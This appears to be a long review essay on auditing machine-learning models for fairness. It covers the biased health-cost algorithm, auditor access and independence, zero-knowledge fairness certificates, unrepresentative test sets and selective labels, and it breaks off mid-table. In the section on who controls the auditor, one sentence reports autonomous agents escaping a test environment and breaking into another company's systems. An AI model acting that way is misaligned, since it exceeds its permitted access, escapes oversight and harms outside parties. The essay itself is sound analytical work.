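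The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but it used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But for patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care cost $1,801 less per year for Black patients. Poorer patients can struggle to get to appointments or take time off work, even with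 insurance, and Black patients may trust the health system less or get different treatment from doctors. Patients who get less care have lower bills, so the algorithm scored Black patients as healthier than equally ill White patients.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The widely quoted 46.5% figure measures the disparity. A repaired algorithm wouldn't necessarily reach it, because the simulation used illnesses that a model can only try to predict.

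A second experiment gives a better idea of what a different model could do. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
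| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model identified. The change also made the model better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding expensive ones.

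Doctors did little to correct the original algorithm. They could consider enrolling any patient who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those who enrolled in the programme were Black. If enrolment had depended on the score alone, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the rest of the model's design. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

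### Would a training certificate have caught it?

*Confidential-PROFITT* can certify demographic parity and equalized odds, but neither measure would have revealed the problem if the company had used cost as the label.

Demographic parity ignores the label. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. In a given year, about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients were above it, a gap of under 2 points. The algorithm would easily have passed a test that allows a 10-point gap, but it would have failed one that requires a ratio of at least 0.8, because it selected Black patients at a higher rate. A company that equalized the rates to pass the second test would have removed Black patients from a programme that already admitted too few of them.

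Equalized odds does use the label, so it matters what the label records. Imagine two groups of 1,000 patients, with 200 seriously ill people in each. In group A, 160 of the ill patients will have high costs next year. In group B, only 100 will, because the others can't get the care they need. Nobody else will have high costs. A model that predicts costs perfectly selects those 160 and 100 people. Measured against the cost label, its true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. Yet it finds 80% of the seriously ill patients in group A and only 50% in group B.

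But an auditor who used the cost label would have made the same mistake, so auditing after training isn't enough to avoid it. A check before training could also have worked. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a data check that compares possible labels. Its developers needed only 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, to identify the label that produced the least bias.

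The manufacturer's own data were also enough to confirm the problem once somebody had pointed it out. The outside researchers contributed a comparison with illness, which neither the company's label nor a certificate based on it would have prompted. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders choose the measure, but a weaker one for waiting to audit until the model is finished.

### What different kinds of access can establish

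Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity from the algorithm's scores and health records, without sending the algorithm new cases. To explain the disparity, they needed to know what the algorithm was predicting, which an auditor usually learns from a company's documents.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access gives auditors too little information. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions, and the results depend on which cases the auditor thought to try. A model may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased.

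With white-box access, auditors can use the model's mathematics to search for inputs that make it fail, instead of guessing. They can also look at what the model represents internally. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander than a batch of harmless answers would be. An auditor could look for traces of group membership inside Calder's model in the same way.

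Documents can also show who decided what and why. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts, which spread more angry and misleading content. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that choice. They accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions, which matter in much of American law.

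These arguments apply more to some measures of fairness than to others. A random sample of answers is enough to estimate the demographic parity gap. Individual fairness fails if even one applicant would get a different decision by belonging to a different group, and white-box methods are much better at finding such cases.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the value of access. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, then trained separate neural networks to act as auditors and estimate each classifier's gap. The auditors received the answers to between 4 and 100 queries. Some received only the classifier's predictions, and others also received its raw scores and internal activity. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 typically reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the auditing network was reasonably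 large. Greater access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Larger auditing networks also reduced the error, but a human auditor who subtracts one average from another needs very little computing power.

Access mattered far more when a company might not report the model's real answers. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at spotting manipulated ones, however much data they had. They averaged 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors with access to the model's raw scores and all its internal layers averaged about 0.7, which is still hardly reliable. Cen and Alur had written two years earlier that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. That guarantee evidently holds only if the company is honest or auditors can check its answers.

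Inspecting a model's code can miss unfair outcomes. In summer 2020, researchers at Northeastern University examined the source code of pymetrics, a company that recommends job candidates to employers. According to their page *Algorithm Audits*, they mainly wanted to know whether the code applied the four-fifths (or 80 percent) rule as the company described, which is a question about procedure. HRD, in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a later Stanford study of 4 million job applications, which found that a hiring tool could pass a bias audit overall and still screen out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles. The hiring-technology company Classet identifies the tool's vendor as pymetrics and says the problem affected roughly one role in ten. The Stanford researchers needed records of actual decisions to find this, and an auditor who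 pooled all the jobs would have missed it.

### Protecting trade secrets

Black-box access largely resolves the confidentiality concern in *Confidential-PROFITT*, but Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary queries to infer features of a model or extract training data.

For deeper audits, Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. Auditors can analyse the model through a remote connection while its weights stay on the company's servers. They can develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then have the tests run on the real ones. Or they can work in a secure room at the company's offices, much as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests rooms with no outside network connection and no way to export data. Contracts can add confidentiality duties, as they do in financial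 auditing.

Auditors of lending models already work under arrangements like these. The American company Upstart uses unusual information in its lending models, including applicants' education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, feared that this would disadvantage borrowers of colour. They and Upstart agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm and two specialist teams tested the model and published four reports.

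The last of these, Relman Colfax (2024), reported no quantitative evidence that any variable was a close proxy for race or another protected characteristic. But it found lower approval rates for Black applicants, and an alternative model that would probably have reduced the disparity while still meeting Upstart's business needs. Even with this much access, the monitor couldn't rule out proxies. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) explains that variables may act as a proxy in combination, which tests of the variables can't rule out.

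The arrangement protected Upstart's secrets and still produced findings that the company might not have wanted to publish. It was also slow, and Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished the analysis for its third report. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center (2024), Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but disagreed with a key one, on the alternative model.

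### Who controls the auditor

Auditors with the best access are often the least independent. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI system integration, found that nearly 75% were internal and that access to data and models was a constraint. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors on a scale from a company reviewing itself to an auditor who has an enforceable right of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the company. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall in between because the company being audited pays for them.

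A company that grants an auditor access can also limit how the auditor uses it. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

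Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of leading AI companies should have at least generous black-box access. For stronger assurances, they want auditors to have more, including model weights, internal risk assessments and records of decisions. An auditor needs much less than this to measure a lender's approval gap, but Calder's auditor could still benefit from an enforceable right to obtain past decisions and repayment records.

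Obermeyer and colleagues avoided the problem by working with a hospital that used the algorithm instead of the company that made it. They took no money from the company and signed no agreement limiting what they could publish. Few auditors have access to a customer with such complete records. Most have to rely on material from the company, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues that even white-box access is insufficient if nobody has verified that material. An auditor could study every weight in Calder's model and still need evidence that the same model was deciding the loans.

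## The case for proving fairness on fresh or live data

A commitment can supply that evidence, because it lets Calder prove later that a decision came from the model it sealed before the audit. Researchers who take the third position build on this. They let Calder train its model however it likes and keep it secret, but they want proof of how the sealed model treats people in cases Calder couldn't prepare for.

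Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can pass a certified audit on data its maker knew beforehand and still be unfair on new data from the same population. They reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, including *Confidential-PROFITT*, which relies on the company's own files. The cryptography in those schemes still works, but proving that a model is fair on one dataset doesn't guarantee that it is fair on another.

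### Sealing the model before drawing the cases

Luck and colleagues propose a remedy called commit-sample-prove. For Calder it would work like this:

1. Calder finishes its model, computes a commitment to it and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws test cases at random from the chosen population and sends them to Calder.
3. Calder runs the sealed model on those cases and gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the model met the fairness limit.

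Calder sees the test cases, but by then it can't change the model.

Swapping the first two steps would leave the cryptography unchanged and the proof just as valid, but the auditor could no longer treat the measured gap as an estimate of the real one. Suppose Calder's model has a gap of 21 points among people who apply through the app. If Calder seals the model first, the auditor's cases are a random sample of how that model treats applicants. With enough cases, the measured gap will be close to 21, and the auditor can calculate how unlikely the model is to pass a 10-point limit by luck. If Calder has seen the cases before settling on a model, the calculation doesn't apply, because the cases and the model are no longer independent. The auditor might then measure a gap of 5 points and learn nothing about how the model treats other applicants.

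This can happen without dishonesty, for example if engineers use a well-known public dataset to pick from fifty candidate models and the auditor then tests the chosen model on the same dataset.

Test data can be fresh in this sense without being recent. An auditor can use a loan file from 2019 if Calder has never had access to it, but not last week's applications if Calder used them to choose its cut-off. This helps with checking equalized odds, which requires loans old enough to show whether the borrower repaid.

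Even an independent sample gives only an estimate, so the procedure allows a margin of error when passing or failing a model. In Luck and colleagues' example for accuracy, the auditor wants a model that is wrong in at most 5% of cases. With 10,000 fresh cases, the auditor could pass any model with a measured error rate of up to 7%. The chance of failing a model that meets the 5% target would then be less than one in a thousand, as would the chance of passing a model with a true error rate above 9%. Models in between could pass or fail. The researchers give a similar guarantee for the demographic parity gap.

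The procedure works with any secure commitment and any suitable zero-knowledge proof, so some older schemes are easy to repair. For example, Luck and colleagues show that an existing proof of a decision tree's accuracy can be used in the third step without changes. Its designers only need to make sure the company commits before it sees the data.

Finding the data is harder. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a known public dataset or reuses a test set the company has largely seen, so someone has to keep supplying cases that are new to Calder. A credit bureau might be able to do this for lenders, but many other kinds of company have no equivalent.

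Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, had already proposed that a regulator test a finished, secret model on cases its maker has never seen. The regulator would then sign a certificate for the model, and customers would accept decisions only from a certified model. The researchers expected unseen cases with reliable labels to be scarce, so they also designed a test for public data, apparently as a fallback. This test makes small random changes to each case, which should leave the person's group and the correct answer unchanged. It assumes that unfair models behave differently from fair ones on the altered cases. The researchers supported this assumption with experiments but couldn't prove it in general, and they accept that some fair models would fail the test.

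Commit-sample-prove doesn't solve the same problem for privacy. *Confidential-DPproof*, another of the six vulnerable schemes, certifies how a company trained its model on its own data, and an auditor can't replace those data with a fresh sample. The scheme's vulnerability weakens the case for certifying private training. Luck and colleagues suggest that individuals could digitally sign their records, which would let the company prove where its training data came from, but they leave the details to future research.

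### Test cases that neither side controls

With commit-sample-prove, Calder still has to trust the auditor to draw the cases honestly. The auditor could choose cases that make the model look better or worse than it is. AudiFair, a system by Masserova and colleagues, addresses this by combining commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, a way for two parties who distrust each other to produce random numbers together.

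In a simple version, Calder picks a number between 0 and 99, say 62, and sends the auditor a commitment to it. The auditor then announces another number, say 81. Calder opens its commitment, and both sides add the two numbers and keep the last two digits, which gives 43. Calder can't change its 62 after hearing the auditor's number, and the auditor chooses 81 without knowing Calder's. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random.

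A public program can turn numbers like these into test cases. Anyone with both can rerun the program and confirm that it produces the same cases, so neither side can slip in its own. If Calder has already sealed its model, it can't adapt the model to the cases.

AudiFair took 42 seconds to produce a proof for an XGBoost model with 100 small trees, using 10,000 test cases with ten facts each, and verifying the proof took 2 seconds. ZKBoost needed at least 22 minutes to prove the training of its 100-tree credit-card model. The comparison is rough because the two systems prove different things on different data, but it suggests that proving how a model behaves is much faster than proving how a company trained it. Masserova and colleagues also tested AudiFair on single decision trees and on neural networks.

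The test cases are only as realistic as the method that turns the coin toss's random numbers into applicants. The program might use the numbers to pick files from a large pool of real ones that Calder hasn't seen, in which case how realistic they are depends on who is in the pool. Or it might use them to generate imaginary applicants from statistics about the population.

Imaginary applicants can match real ones on each characteristic and still give the wrong measure of fairness. Suppose Calder's model approves anyone who either earns more than £30,000 or has been in the same job for five years. In both groups, half of the applicants meet the income condition and half meet the job condition. In group A the two conditions are unrelated, so 75% of applicants meet at least one. In group B the same half meets both, so only 50% are approved, and the true gap is 25 percentage points. If a program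 generated applicants by drawing income and job history separately, it would match both groups' figures for each condition, but the model would approve 75% of each group and the measured gap would be zero.

Equalized odds would be even harder to test this way. An imaginary applicant never repays or defaults, so the program would have to generate the outcome too.

Masserova and colleagues set four goals for AudiFair: keeping the model private, catching a dishonest company, certifying the model before launch, and generating the test data transparently. They don't include making the data realistic. A regulator would have to supply and defend a good method for generating realistic data, though critics could examine the method if it were public. An auditor using generated data wouldn't have to wait for real applications, and so could stop an unfair model before it refused anybody.

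### Checking the decisions that applicants receive

The most direct way to get test cases that resemble Calder's applicants is to use the applicants themselves. Franzese and colleagues proposed "online fairness certificates", which prove that a model is fair on the data a company receives while the model is in use. Their 2024 preprint describes the three phases of their system, OATH, in detail.

In the first phase, before launch, Calder commits to its model and to a set of files, chooses a cut-off for each group, and proves that the gap on those files is below the limit. For the largest of the five datasets in the preprint, with 45,222 records, this took under three minutes. Calder can choose the files itself because the later phases will show whether the model is unfair to the people who apply. But some lenders may want or need to avoid separate cut-offs.

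In the second phase, Calder starts taking applications. When Ruth applies through the app, her phone digitally signs her application and sends it to Calder. Calder checks her signature, runs the sealed model and returns its decision, with its own signature covering both the application and the decision. Ruth's phone checks that signature, then sends the auditor a short string called a hash, which serves as a commitment to the application and the decision. If Calder later alters its record of either one, it risks getting caught.

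The signatures are there to settle disputes. If Calder's record of an application doesn't match the hash, either side can show the auditor what the other signed. The auditor sees an application only when it is disputed.

In the preprint's tests, the second phase took about a quarter of a second per application. A zero-knowledge proof for every decision would be far slower. Franzese and colleagues estimate that even a highly optimized system would need about nine minutes to prove one answer from a large image-recognition network. OATH avoids most of this work by postponing the proofs and checking only some decisions.

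The third phase is the audit, and applicants don't take part in it. Calder commits to its records of all the applications and decisions, and proves that the gap across all of them is below the limit. This proof takes fairly little computation because it only involves counting. The auditor then picks the same number of records at random from each group. For each one, Calder has to prove that the sealed model gave that decision and that the record matches the hash the applicant sent. Cryptographers call this cut-and-choose.

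Suppose false records have changed the measured gap by an amount ε. If the auditor checks ν records from each group, then

chance that nobody notices ≤ (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 200 checks per group, the chance of missing a change of 5 percentage points is 0.975^200, or about 0.6%. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of applications, so 400 checks would be as good for 1.5 million applicants as for 1,500. Catching smaller changes takes more checks. With 3,800 per group, the chance of missing a change of one point is about 1 in 190 million, and the chance of missing a change of half a point is about 1 in 14,000.

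Franzese and colleagues ran these tests on a laptop that simulated all the parties. For logistic regression, an audit with those 7,600 checks took about 83 minutes, most of it spent confirming that records matched their hashes.

For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, the preprint estimates an average of 9.7 seconds per application, including applications the auditor doesn't check. If the estimate assumes a million applications, as the preprint's logistic regression figures suggest, the whole audit would take about 112 days of computing. OATH therefore looks practical for the simple models that many lenders use, but much less so for large networks.

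OATH also requires more of applicants than an ordinary audit does. Each applicant needs a digital key and software that signs the application, checks Calder's reply and sends the hash. Applicants also have to state their group, because the system treats group membership as part of the application. Franzese and colleagues assume that applicants give true information, that somebody has checked their identities, and that the applicants, the company and the auditor don't collude. They rely on the law to punish people who lie on loan applications.

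Few applicants would do any of this by hand. Calder's app would presumably do it for them, but then they would be relying on Calder's software for a step meant to keep Calder honest. It would be safer if the regulator supplied that part of the software or independent experts inspected it.

OATH's great strength is that it tests the model on the people the model judged. If 1,500 people applied in March, the audit checks the gap among those 1,500, so nobody has to argue about whether they are a representative sample. The drawback is that the result arrives after Calder has made the decisions, and it applies only to March. Luck and colleagues include OATH among the schemes that withstand the problem they found, but note that its proofs cover only applications already submitted. To learn about April, the auditor has to wait and run another audit.

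The preprint includes a version of the audit for equalized odds, but the wait is longer because that measure depends on whether borrowers repay. Calder might not know that for years about the people it approved in March.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy et al., 2026), a student project at MIT, extends OATH's audit to individual fairness. One version compares every pair of applicants and checks that those with similar finances got the same decision, which takes more than 1.1 million comparisons for 1,500 applicants. Another reruns each application with only the group changed. This takes one extra run per applicant, but the company has to prove that nothing else in the application was altered. In both versions, the auditor learns whether any violation occurred but not whom it affected. This protects applicants' privacy, but a person who was treated unfairly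 may never find out.

### Certificates that need no test set

FairProof certifies individual fairness using only the applicant's own application. Yadav and colleagues designed the system partly to avoid depending on an auditor's reference dataset or a trusted third party. Because Calder has committed to its model, applicants can also confirm that the same model evaluated all of them.

FairProof works on a common type of neural network that divides all possible applications into flat-sided regions and applies a single linear formula within each. The algorithm searches outward from Ruth's application through neighbouring regions until it reaches the nearest boundary where the decision would change. It repeats the search for each possible group and keeps the shortest distance. If the boundary is 0.5 away with Ruth in group A and 0.3 away with her in group B, the certificate gives 0.3.

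Finding the exact distance would make the proof too slow, so FairProof calculates a lower bound with simpler arithmetic. The model may therefore be fairer to Ruth than her certificate indicates, but not less fair. The certificate is only 43.5 KB for an applicant in the German credit data.

The main limitation is network size. In Franzese and colleagues' comparison, FairProof took about four minutes per applicant while the applicant waited, for a network with only 130 parameters. Applicants also can't see the overall pattern from their own certificates. Group B applicants might all receive smaller distances than group A applicants, and nobody would notice unless somebody collected the certificates and compared them.

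*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents FairZK, a system that can certify group fairness for much larger networks. It calculates an upper bound on unfairness from the model's weights and summary statistics about the population, without running any cases through the model. The statistics are the difference between the groups' averages for each input, and the furthest anyone's value lies from their own group's average.

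Suppose Calder's model is a logistic regression that adds 0.05 to an applicant's total for every £1,000 of income and subtracts 0.1 for every £1,000 of debt. If people in group A earn £8,000 more on average than people in group B and have £2,000 less debt, their average total is 0.4 higher because of income and 0.2 higher because of debt, a difference of 0.6. The model converts each total into a probability, and a change of 1 in the total can never change the probability by more than 0.25. The difference of 0.6 therefore contributes at most 0.15 to the bound, which must also allow for variation within each group. In a neural network, the calculation has to follow these differences through each layer.

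The work needed to produce a FairZK proof depends on the size of the network, not the number of test cases. FairZK produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OATH would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters.

This method gains speed by computing a bound on unfairness instead of measuring it. Zhang and colleagues report that their bounds correlate closely with the fairness of the models they tested, but a fair model could still have a bound above the permitted limit.

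A bigger difficulty for a lender is that FairZK limits the difference between the groups' average scores, but Calder approves everyone above a cut-off. If everyone in group A scored 0.51 and everyone in group B scored 0.49, the averages would differ by 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.50, Calder would approve all of group A and none of group B.

Zhang and colleagues suggest taking the statistics from census data, or from a large private dataset together with a proof that the company calculated the statistics correctly. Census data are useful because Calder doesn't control them, but they describe the whole country rather than the people who apply through Calder's app.

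### Hiding the real test among many cases

An auditor can get some protection without proving anything about the model. A company that can tell which cases an auditor is using could answer them differently from its customers' applications. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, make this harder by having the company answer many more cases than the auditor needs. The auditor then collects only some of the answers, using a technique called private information retrieval, which keeps the company from learning which ones. To hide unfairness, the company would have to falsify answers throughout the larger set. The auditor can also include cases whose true answers are already known, perhaps from using the company's public service. If a tenth of the answers were false and the auditor had 50 such cases that the company couldn't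 recognize, the chance of catching at least one false answer would be over 99%. A version of the technique also lets the auditor confirm that the company didn't change its answers partway through. The company doesn't have to alter its model, and the method requires little extra computation. It gives the auditor a good chance of detecting false answers, but it doesn't prove that the answers came from the model in use.

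### The methods side by side

The times in this table come from different machines and models. OATH's are from the 2024 preprint.

| Method | What it certifies | Whose data | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-sample-prove | A limit on the gap or error rate in the sampled population, within a margin | Fresh cases that the auditor draws | After the company seals the model, usually before launch | Depends on the proof used and rises with the number of cases |
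| AudiFair | That the sealed model meets a fairness limit on the test cases | Cases generated openly with shared randomness | Before launch | 42 seconds to prove and 2 to verify, for 10,000 cases and 100 trees |
| OATH | A limit on the gap among actual applicants, with a small chance of missing false records | People who applied while the model was in use | During use, with an audit after each batch | About 0.25 seconds per application and 83 minutes per audit, for logistic regression |
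| FairProof | How far one person's facts can change before the decision might flip | That person's own application | With each decision | About 1.2 minutes per applicant on German credit data, for very small networks |
| FairZK | An upper bound on the difference between groups' average scores | Summary statistics, such as census figures | Any time after training | 343 seconds for 47 million parameters |
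| Oblivious audit | No proof about the model, but a measured gap that is harder to falsify | Cases the auditor selects secretly from a larger set | Any time after training | Little extra computing, but the company must answer many more cases |

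## How a test set can fail to represent the people judged

Researchers disagree about whether a representative test set should match the company's training data or the people judged. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, use the company's own data as the standard and count any departure from them as a flaw in the audit. According to *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), the reference population should at the very least be the one the company uses the model on, not the one it trained the model on. Matching the people judged is the better standard if the purpose is to protect applicants.

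Suppose Calder has a new model that approves 60% of group A wherever they live. It approves 60% of group B in cities but only 30% of group B in rural areas. The gap then depends on where the members of group B live:

gap = 30 points × rural share of group B

If 10% of the group B cases in the auditor's test set are rural, the model approves 57% of group B and the gap is 3 points. If half of the real group B applicants are rural, the model approves 45% of them and the gap is 15 points. Calder would meet a 10-point limit on the test set but exceed it in practice. Testing a million cases from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the 3-point gap.

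The auditor can correct this by reweighting, or counting the rural cases more heavily so that they make up half of group B instead of a tenth. This gives the right answer, 15 points, without any new cases. But the auditor must know the true rural share and where each person in the test set lives. The rural people in the test set must also resemble the rural people who apply. If those in the test set are mostly retired farmers and the applicants are mostly young families, the 30% may be wrong too.

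Who counts as "the people judged" is open to some argument. *The Fragility of Fairness* asks whether to assess a hiring system on the people who apply to that company or on everyone who applies for similar jobs. The two populations can differ because people may avoid companies they expect to reject them. If rural members of group B hear that Calder turns them down and stop applying, the gap among its applicants will shrink even though the model hasn't changed.

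Engineers usually get a test set by splitting the company's files at random, so any peculiarity of the files ends up in both the training set and the test set. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, point out that a bias in old files may have causes that won't recur. They suggest matching members of different groups who are otherwise comparable and testing the model on them. At Calder, comparing rural applicants with one another would expose the 30-point difference even if the test set contained few of them. But matching is sound only if the facts used to compare people are fair. If group B earns less because of past discrimination, comparing only people with equal incomes leaves the effect of that discrimination out of the result.

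### Borrowing another population's data

An auditor who can't get data on a company's customers may have to use data on other people. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measure how far apart two populations are by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between them in the share of people who belong to any given set. They proved that for any distance α, there are two populations that far apart and a model whose fairness gap differs by α between them.

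In one construction, some people carry a marker. The model approves a random half of the people without the marker, whatever their group. Among people with the marker, it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Nobody in the company's population has the marker, so the two groups' approval rates are equal there. In the auditor's population, a share α has it, so the rates differ by α.

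This proves that an error of that size is possible, but not that it is typical. The error can also exceed α, especially for small groups. Suppose Calder has 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and its model approves every member of group B in a city and none in the countryside. Raising group B's rural share from 10% to 50% changes only 200 of the 1,500 people, a distance of 0.13, but shifts the gap in approval rates by 40 percentage points.

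An experiment with real data also produced large errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then audited it with people from each of the other states. The true gap between men and women was 1 point, but estimates from the other states' data were off by about 13 points on average. The researchers assume an auditor would tolerate a gap of up to 20 points, a loose translation of the 80 percent rule. By that standard, an auditor using data from Nebraska, Wyoming, Idaho, Utah, North Dakota or South Dakota would have reached the wrong verdict.

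The data for this experiment came from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). That paper had already shown that moving a model from one state to another could raise or lower its accuracy and its fairness. Even a model adjusted to equalize approval rates in its home state could have unequal rates in another.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company supply the test cases. In their scheme, P2NIA, the auditor asks the company for a certain number of cases and names the group it is interested in. The company runs its model on its own files and disguises them, either by adding random noise or by generating imaginary people with similar statistics. The auditor receives the disguised cases with their outcomes and the model's decisions, and calculates the gap without querying the model.

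Adding noise needn't spoil the calculation. An auditor could ask people a sensitive yes-or-no question and have each of them toss a coin in secret. Those who get tails answer truthfully, while those who get heads toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. If 30% of them would truthfully answer yes, about 40% will say yes, because half of the 30% answer truthfully and the second toss makes a quarter of everybody say yes. The auditor can work back from 40% to 30% without knowing whose answers were true.

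In tests on two census datasets, the disguised files gave gaps close to the real ones, at least when the privacy protection was weak. Stronger protection made the estimates less accurate. An ordinary black-box audit did much worse, but the researchers had its auditor pick each fact about a person at random from all possible values, so a 90-year-old was as likely as a 40-year-old. A real auditor with census data would do better.

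A more serious objection is that the company now chooses the test data. The researchers take the company's files as the truth and assume that it reports its model's answers honestly. If Calder's files all came from its branches, the auditor would get an accurate estimate of the gap among branch customers and learn nothing about the people who use the app. The scheme also gives up cases that are new to the company, which Luck and colleagues considered essential.

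P2NIA could still be useful alongside outside information. An auditor could compare the supplied cases with census figures for the area Calder serves, or with the number of applications it reports to its regulator. Using live data, as in OATH, would settle whether the cases resemble the people judged, but the auditor would have to wait until the model has made its decisions.

### Groups missing from the test set

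Reweighting can't help if a group is barely in the test set. Tests of face-analysis programs are the best-known example. For years the standard test of face recognition was LFW, a collection of celebrity photographs. By one estimate, 77.5% of the people in it were men and 83.5% were White. One system's reported accuracy on LFW was 97.35%, with no breakdown by race or sex.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled the skin type of everyone they could in two newer benchmarks. In IJB-A, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin, and only 22 people (4.4%) were women with darker skin. In Adience, the other benchmark, 86.2% had lighter skin.

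So they built their own test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of it. The researchers used it to test three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The last column of the table applies each program's error rates to the mix of people in IJB-A.

| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone in the new test set | Everyone, with IJB-A's mix |
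|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 5.1% |

With IJB-A's mix of faces, IBM's program would have seemed wrong about one face in twenty, even though it was wrong about one in three darker-skinned women. Averages over the new test set hide this too, and we can see the problem only because Buolamwini and Gebru reported each subgroup separately.

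Photo quality might have caused the difference in error rates, since the European photographs tended to be sharper. The researchers therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were of consistent quality and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The programs misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women there, and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned people of either sex.

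All three companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. In a second test in August 2018, their error rates for darker-skinned women were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. The companies had not received the test set, so they couldn't have trained on it. Amazon's program, which the original audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women in the same test.

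The remedy here is stratified sampling, in which the auditor decides in advance how many people to include from each subgroup. The test set then has enough people from each subgroup to measure how the program treats them, but its proportions may differ from those of the people judged. For example, one-fifth of the people in a test set drawn from six parliaments were darker-skinned women, a proportion that few companies would find among their customers. To estimate the error rate for a particular company's customers, the auditor must reweight the results to match them.

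Stratified sampling ensures coverage only of the subgroups that someone thought to list. It also assumes that the people chosen are typical of their subgroup. Official portraits are well lit, and most of the people in them face the camera, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

A test set can contain the right people but lack the information needed to judge them. Calder never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields where it arises, including hiring, child welfare and medical testing, where doctors learn the result only for patients they test.

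An auditor who measures equalized odds on people who got loans in the past can miss a large difference. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the demographic parity gap isn't affected.

Suppose 800 people in group A and 300 in group B would repay a loan. Calder's old rules gave loans to 720 of those in group A but only 150 of those in group B. Both the old rules and the new model favour people with long credit histories. Of the people who would repay, the new model approves 90% of those who got loans under the old rules and 50% of those who didn't.

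| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
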